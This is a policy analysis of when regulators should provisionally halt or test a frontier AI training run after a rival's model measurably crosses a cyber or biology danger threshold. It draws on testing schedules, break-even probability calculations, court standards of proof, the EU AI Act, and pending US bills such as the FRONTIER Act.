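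Astra gives a rough idea of how long this takes in cybersecurity. After only a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not confirm that level until 1 September.

Biological capability takes longer to measure when the test is an uplift trial with novices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which the novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a weapons attack. The laboratory phase of Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis.

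Even a full test is not always conclusive. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on its long tasks, which was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. A halt might therefore never end if lifting it required a test to show clearly that a model was below the threshold.

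### Safety margins and testing intervals

Developers can't run full tests continuously, so they test at intervals and set a warning line below the trigger. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and at least every three months. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning line and the trigger.

The buffer has to cover both the growth between tests and whatever the tests miss. If b is the buffer, g the growth in effective compute between tests, and u the factor by which a test understates the model, the developer catches the model in time only if

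b > g × u

A sixfold buffer with fourfold growth is enough only if the test understates the model by a factor of 1.5 or less. But Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimate that leaving out a single elicitation technique can make a test understate the model by a factor of five, which would require a buffer of more than 20. If a checkpoint has had no post-training, and post-training would improve it tenfold, the buffer has to exceed 40. The warning line would then catch models more than a year behind the trigger and stop a great deal of harmless work. A short post-training before each test is worthwhile because it reduces how much the test understates the model.

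Anthropic found the original scheme hard to follow. In its October 2024 review, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it could not confidently predict the sixfold buffer. It lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It considered the missing buffer a minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. That was reasonable at the time, but Mythos Preview was later about four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

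The current schedules are looser. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models, and any internally deployed models that Anthropic decides could add significant risk. By that description, the schedule would not cover a run that has not yet produced a model anyone uses.

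OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests before each covered deployment, and on a checkpoint if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. It sets no fixed testing interval for a run in progress. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve companies' policies addressed when or how often to test, and seven set conditions for halting development. California's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

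A fixed number of months between tests allows more growth when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. In six months, it would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. The old sixfold buffer would cover threefold growth but not ninefold, and METR's estimate puts Anthropic near the doubled rate. A rule that required a test after every fourfold growth or every three months, whichever came first, would adjust automatically, but the developer would have to estimate its own effective compute.

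Insensitive tests add a further delay. In Bova and colleagues' model, with the sensitivity used earlier (two per tenfold increase in effective compute), even a developer that tested constantly would on average notice a crossing only once its AI model had about three times the effective compute needed to cross the threshold. At the usual pace of progress, that is four to six months late. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests close to the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers, which limits the delay.

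Declaring a threshold crossed as a precaution also adds a margin. It protects against late detection, but it is weaker evidence about other developers' models than a confirmed crossing, which is another reason to measure their runs directly.

### What outsiders can examine now

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR had the deepest access yet to a leading company's internal data, but it did not try the unreleased models. For an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of access works well for checking compute records, data and testing methods, but it can't replace tests on the model.

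Government institutes do test models, usually when the models are nearly ready for release. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its general release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by UK AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research, and a UK AISI evaluation of how well monitors can oversee the model. Outside reviewers' time with a model has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. The longest of these periods would be enough for a cyber evaluation like the one OpenAI ran on Astra, but not for a biology trial with novices.

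Amodei's proposal to give evaluators access much like an employee's would mainly make measurement faster. Evaluators who already had accounts, secure machines and a working knowledge of the company's code could measure loss on the day of a rival's announcement, whereas newcomers might first spend a week or more on contracts and security checks. But wider access creates more opportunities to steal or tamper with a model, so the number of evaluators would have to stay small.

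### A sequence for stopping and testing

OpenAI put Astra through a sequence of this kind in August, though the model and the tests were its own. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model two days after confirming that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI ended the halt because it judged its safeguards adequate, even though the test had come out positive.

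The table outlines how a regulator might handle a training run at company B after its rival, company A, announces that measurements show its model has crossed the cyber danger threshold. Company B is halfway through a 90-day pretraining run of similar size. The dates are illustrative.

| Date | Step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A announces the crossing and gives the regulator its test and its margin over the trigger | Which runs are close enough in compute to stop |
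| 2 March | B saves a checkpoint; a provisional halt begins, with testing exempt | None |
| 4 March | B declares its compute and data; evaluators measure loss | Release the run if it is far smaller or weaker than A's and B has not trained it on a stronger model's answers |
| 8 March | Evaluators finish benchmarks on the checkpoint | If scores are already high, go straight to the full test |
| 19 March | Evaluators finish the short post-training of B's checkpoint and of A's pretrained network | Release B's run with a date for its next test if it is far behind; otherwise begin the full test |
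| 13 April | Evaluators finish the full cyber test | Release the run if the result is below the warning line; otherwise continue the halt until B has adequate safeguards |

The longest path takes six weeks. If B used 100,000 chips at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million over the six weeks. B could recover much of that by using the chips for other work. A run cleared after the first measurements would lose only two days.

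A regulator could further reduce the disruption by letting pretraining continue and stopping only reinforcement learning and internal use. Over six weeks, the compute used in B's run would slightly less than double, which is a small gain compared with what post-training can add. This option looks even better for a biology trigger, because a trial with novices would extend the halt to mid-May at the earliest. The risk is that someone steals a stronger pretrained network in the meantime.

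Testing also needs secure infrastructure. In August, OpenAI had to move its Astra work into more isolated environments before much of it could resume, and it moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, which it estimates takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. A company that had not prepared such environments would miss the March dates even if it cooperated fully.

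The schedule also assumes that evaluators can run A's test on B's model. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Unless developers and regulators agree on the tests before a crossing, the provisional halt could expire while they are still arguing over what to measure.

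## What standard of proof should a halt on an untested run meet?

The standard should depend mainly on how long the halt lasts and whether it is certain to end. With the illustrative numbers below, a two-week halt for testing is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 17%, and a halt with no end date is worthwhile if it is above about 75%. Courts treat brief and indefinite restraints differently for much the same reason. The US bills of late 2026 mostly apply to one model at a time, so they fit a provisional halt on a single run better than a halt on every run of similar scale.

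### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an untested run is dangerous, H the cost of halting a safe run, and L the cost of letting a dangerous one continue. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and not halting has an expected cost of p × L. Halting is therefore the better choice when

p > H / (H + L)

L is only the harm that the halt would prevent, which is much less than the full damage of a catastrophe. Most dangerous models would probably cause no disaster in any given fortnight, and a halt achieves nothing if thieves already have the parameters. H should include losses to customers as well as to the developer, but not sales that move to a rival, because those are not a loss to society.

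At the earlier figure of $4.8 million a day, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs $67 million. If the delay costs developers and customers another $133 million, H is $200 million. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and halting a dangerous run for two weeks lowers the chance of one by a percentage point, L is $1 billion. The break-even probability is then 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%.

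Now suppose the halt has no end date and ends up lasting two years. The model would be obsolete by then and its developer would have lost many customers, so let H be $30 billion. L grows more slowly, because other developers would probably reach the same capability within months and defenders would have had time to prepare. If the long halt lowers the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, L is $10 billion and the break-even probability is 75%.

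The open-ended halt needs more evidence because its cost to a safe run is 150 times as large, while the harm it prevents is only ten times as large. If both had grown in proportion to the length of the halt, the break-even probability would still be 17%, and a six-week halt might well have the same threshold as a two-week one. A regulator rarely has to order a long halt on inference alone, since it can order a short one and decide again once it has test results.

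The size of the possible catastrophe matters just as much. This table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Damage from a catastrophe | Break-even for two weeks | Break-even for an open-ended halt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 67% | 97% |
| $100 billion | 17% | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 23% |

Two people can therefore agree on the probability that a rival's run is dangerous and still disagree about stopping it. Someone who fears human extinction will set L so high that almost any probability justifies a halt. If L were unlimited, the rule would justify stopping every run with any chance of being dangerous, even very small runs, so it would not help a regulator choose which runs to stop.

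One model's crossing raised the probability that an equal-compute rival's model would also cross the threshold from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 32%, depending on the prior. Both results are high enough to justify the two-week halt in the $100 billion case but too low to justify the open-ended one. If the finding was only precautionary and the prior was 10%, the probability was 11%, which is too low to justify either halt.

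The 17% figure assumes that the short halt stays short. If there is a 5% chance that it turns into the two-year halt, the expected H rises to $1.69 billion and the expected L to $1.45 billion, which raises the break-even probability to 54%. A firm expiry date would therefore strengthen the case for a provisional halt more than a better estimate of what idle chips cost.

There is little direct evidence about H. The nearest case is Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay together with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time. Parekh relays that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't regard a delay of several weeks as ruinous. But Anthropic chose the timing, and a regulator that interrupted a run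 halfway through would probably cause more disruption.

An order to test without halting the run needs the least evidence. If testing costs $10 million and prompt results prevent half of the $1 billion loss, the break-even probability is 2%.

### What the legal standards would require

Courts don't usually put numbers on standards of proof, but the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff asked US federal judges to do so in a survey published in 1982. The table gives rounded versions of their average answers for reasonable suspicion and for clear and convincing evidence. The last column is the ratio of losses at which the decision rule gives that probability.

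| Standard | Where US courts use it | Rough probability | Costs that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | L is 2.3 times H |
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil cases | Over 50% | L equals H |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite commitment to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | H is three times L |

The pattern fits the decision rule. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state must meet a higher standard than the balance of probabilities to commit someone indefinitely, because a mistaken commitment harms the patient more than a mistaken release harms the state. A police officer needs much less evidence to stop someone briefly.

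Reasonable suspicion also requires the officer to have specific facts about the person stopped. This is awkward for an inference from another company's model, because "a rival's model crossed the threshold, and this run used as much compute" is a fact about a group. A developer could fairly reply that nothing about its own run has raised suspicion.

American law sometimes allows brief stops without individual suspicion. In *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a roadside checkpoint where police stopped every driver to look for signs of drinking. The average delay was about 25 seconds, and about 1.6% of the drivers were drunk. The Court accepted this low rate because the stop was short, the police treated everyone alike, and drunk driving kills many people. A two-week halt on all large runs is closer to this checkpoint than to a search of one suspect, although two weeks of a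 frontier company's time is a far greater imposition than 25 seconds.

Someone also has to bear the burden of proof, which decides who loses if the evidence is inadequate. For an untested run, the evidence will usually be inadequate at first, and only the developer can quickly produce more. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to test at once, whereas it would gain by staying ignorant if the regulator bore the burden and the developer had no duty to test. But the developer may be unable to prove that its model is safe, since tests of the most capable models often fail to rule out danger. A fair rule would therefore have to specify in advance what evidence is enough to lift the halt.

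### Precaution needs some evidence

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting before there is proof. An influential version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This allows a regulator to act under uncertainty but doesn't specify how much evidence the regulator needs.

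A European court gave a partial answer in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU withdrew its authorisation in 1998 because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines less effective. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that the evidence did not show an immediate risk.

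The court upheld the ban anyway. It held that the authorities need not wait for full scientific proof of a risk, and may depart from their committee's opinion if they give proper scientific reasons. But they can't act on a purely hypothetical risk based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The data available at the time must adequately support the concern. In a companion case, *Alpharma v Council*, the court also upheld the withdrawal of another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, on which the committee had given no opinion. Some of the evidence in that case concerned related antibiotics, so European judges have accepted a degree of reasoning from one product to another.

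A measurement showing that a rival's model had crossed the threshold with similar compute would probably meet this test for a short halt, especially if the regulator had also compared the two companies' pretraining loss. The mere possibility that some company has an undisclosed breakthrough would not meet it. The Pfizer rule thus requires a minimum of evidence, which the decision rule does not when someone sets L at infinity.

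The virginiamycin case is less reassuring about temporary measures, because the EU never restored the authorisation and from 2006 banned the remaining antibiotics used to promote growth. The EU may well have been right, but a developer facing a "provisional" halt could reasonably ask what would oblige the regulator to lift it.

### One developer or a whole class

In US law, how much process a company can demand depends on whether the government is making a general rule or deciding about that company. Two Colorado cases established the distinction. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street, with each owner's share depending on the benefit to that owner's land. The Supreme Court held that the owners were entitled to a hearing to present evidence and argument. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the state raised the valuation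 of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The Court held that no owner had a constitutional right to a hearing on the increase, because it applied generally and the owners could seek a remedy through the political process.

A rule requiring every run above a certain amount of compute to stop for two weeks after a measured crossing looks like the Bi-Metallic case. The regulator would need evidence about the class, such as how often runs of that scale turn out dangerous, but not about each run. It would normally have to publish a draft and take comments before adopting the rule, so it would need to write the rule before any crossing. An order for company B to stop because its methods resemble company A's looks like the Londoner case. B could dispute how much compute it used and how similar the methods are.

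The AI case doesn't fit the general category perfectly. Part of the reasoning in Bi-Metallic was that a government can't hear everyone subject to a general rule, but a regulator could easily hear five AI companies. If a rule covered only one or two known runs, companies could argue that it was really an individual decision. Courts would probably look at whether the grounds were general, so a threshold would be much easier to defend if it were chosen before anyone knew whose runs it would cover.

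An individual right to a hearing can sometimes be met by a hearing after the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law letting inspectors immediately stop a mining operation that posed an imminent danger. The law set standards for issuing the orders and gave the mine's owner a prompt chance to challenge them. A provisional halt on one run could work the same way.

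Either kind of halt would need a clear statutory basis. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stretched existing export rules to cover a single company. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), US courts have expected clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic significance, and the power to halt every frontier run would be one.

### The EU's presumption from compute

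Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the presumption is in effect a claim about how the model compares with other developers' models.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can apply before a training run is finished. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model is classified as having systemic risk. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and the Commission doesn't have to test the model before it is classified.

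The consequences are mild compared with a halt. The developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a particular risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act mainly governs models on the EU market, so these powers don't clearly cover a training run elsewhere. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

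Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI, but that companies have been turning to other methods, such as longer reasoning at the time of use. The AI Act partly allows for this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Its definition is also dated, because a model trained with just over 10^25 operations might have matched the most advanced models when legislators agreed the text but may not now.

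That inaccuracy matters less because the presumption leads to testing and paperwork. Under the decision rule, a low probability is enough to justify a light burden, but the same presumption would be a poor basis for an open-ended halt.

### The Code of Practice's similar-model test

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows a developer to skip independent external evaluation for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable.

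The conditions are strict. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this only for the developer's own models and for others on which the developer has all the necessary information. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. There must also be no new way for serious harm to occur, and no known difference between the models that would foreseeably increase the risk.

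The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The test only supports inferring one model's safety from another's, and the Code has no matching test for "similarly dangerous". A regulator could write one by reversing the conditions. An untested run would be presumed dangerous if a rival's model had measurably crossed the trigger, the run had used at least a third as much compute as that model, and a checkpoint from the run scored at least as high on the same quick benchmarks after the same short post-training. This test would use much more evidence than compute alone and would give the developer specific claims to rebut.

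A "similarly dangerous" test could reasonably be looser than the Code's test for similarly safe models, because wrongly halting a run delays the developer by a few weeks, while wrongly judging a model similarly safe lets a dangerous model avoid outside evaluation. But the Code requires detailed knowledge of both models, which a regulator usually lacks on the day one model crosses the threshold. That requirement is a reason to be wary of inferring danger from compute alone.

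### Should everyone stop, or only the developer that tested?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to proposing a halt to every large run at once. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for the US government. The first is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. They don't make the pause depend on one company's test result, but a model crossing a danger threshold would presumably strengthen their case. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants to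 ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

A general stop spares regulators from working out which runs are similar. Its main weakness is that it treats different models as though they shared a design. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 because the aircraft had the same flight-control software, but it did not ground every airliner of that size. Amodei also objects that stopping AI development would let authoritarian states build it first and would give up great benefits. Lifland and colleagues answer that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models, so the reply is stronger for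 a pause of weeks than for one of years.

Amodei's own position is closer to stopping only models that tests have shown to be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely. This approach relies on direct evidence and keeps a developer from losing weeks of work because of a rival's announcement.

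A developer can avoid a halt by not testing. Mandatory tests are the natural answer, and a coalition of advocacy groups asked for them in a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter calls for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". If nobody could use a model before such a test, there would be few untested finished models to make inferences about. Mandatory tests work less well for a run in progress, which may have no post-trained model to test even though someone could still steal its parameters.

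Critics also doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its chief executive's words. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says that a leaked draft bill the company had been circulating would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. If so, even a test showing that a model is dangerous might not be enough to stop its release.

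The remaining option is to halt similar runs provisionally and let each developer rebut the presumption. No prominent sponsor has proposed exactly this for a whole class of runs. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representative Jay Obernolte, comes closest because it would allow short provisional orders against single models. The EU's presumption includes the other element, since it automatically puts the burden on the developer based on compute.

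A developer's best argument against this option is that it might be unable to rebut the case for a halt. It would have to show that an unfinished model lacks a capability, using a test its rival designed, while its hardware stood idle. A leading company could also time its announcement to interrupt a competitor's run. A regulator could address much of this by publishing the scores that would let a run resume, accepting only threshold crossings that an outsider had confirmed, and ending the halt automatically if the evaluators were late. Ending it automatically would sometimes let training resume on a dangerous model. But if the regulator could extend the halt whenever its tests ran late, the halt could last indefinitely, and by the earlier calculation even a 5% chance of a two-year halt more than triples the evidence the regulator should need.

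For leading rivals with similar compute, a provisional halt fits the evidence best. One measured crossing usually makes danger likely enough to justify a delay of a few weeks, but almost never an indefinite one. For a developer with a tenth of the compute, an order to test is usually enough.

### What the US bills would allow

In early December 2026, three main frontier AI bills were pending in Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

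The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for a halt. The bill is H.R. 9925, and Representative Lori Trahan is an original cosponsor (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding.

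The developer could seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The Secretary would also have to state the conditions for lifting the order and lift it once the developer met them. These limits make it much less likely that a halt would become open-ended. Forty-five days would be just long enough for the six-week timetable of a full cyber test, but not for a biology trial with novices.

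The summary gives no standard of proof for the hearing. The default in formal agency hearings is the balance of probabilities, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), but much would depend on what the Secretary had to prove. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to certain harms, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Suppose an untested run has a 32% chance of being dangerous. The government could argue that this chance is itself a material risk, which would be easy to prove. The developer could argue that there is no risk unless its model has the capability, and that it probably doesn't. A rival's model crossing the threshold could justify an order on the government's reading but would rarely be enough on the developer's.

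The definitions also create a problem for unfinished runs. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A developer halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could claim that it has no frontier model yet, even though the summary lists development among the things the Secretary may suspend. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below the threshold. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though improving efficiency is a reason to lower it.

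The July bill uses something close to the decision rule for its regular assessments of the largest developers. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The summary includes no such test for the emergency power. However, that power would be the only way for a federal agency to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another order like the one against Fable 5 on those grounds. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, about twice the cost of idling 100,000 chips.

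Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Jacobs describes its emergency authority as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That wording suits a model that has tested positive for a dangerous capability better than one whose danger a regulator has inferred from a rival's model. But government evaluators inside the companies would test models before even internal use, so regulators would need the inference for less time.

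The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. If CAISI set the same compute limit for every company, it could come close to stopping all runs above a given scale. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not be available for 18 months. At the usual pace of progress, effective compute would grow roughly 30- to 160-fold in that time.

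Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced by his office on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, whether or not a rival's model has crossed a danger threshold. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, though, the approval applies to release, so it would do little about a run still in training.

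| Bill | Stop every run of similar scale | Stop a model that tested as dangerous | Stop an untested run provisionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No general power, only separate orders | Yes | Possibly, for 45 days, if the run counts as a frontier model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Perhaps indirectly, through limits on inputs after 18 months | Yes | Only if it poses a serious and immediate danger |
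| MONITOR Act | Release only, until each model has approval | Yes, at release | Release only |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had also been working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Stanciuc reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on the bills then before it. A White House body called the SI Force may change practice sooner, because it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If their contracts allow it, these auditors could at least begin measuring a run on the day a rival announces that its model has crossed a danger threshold.
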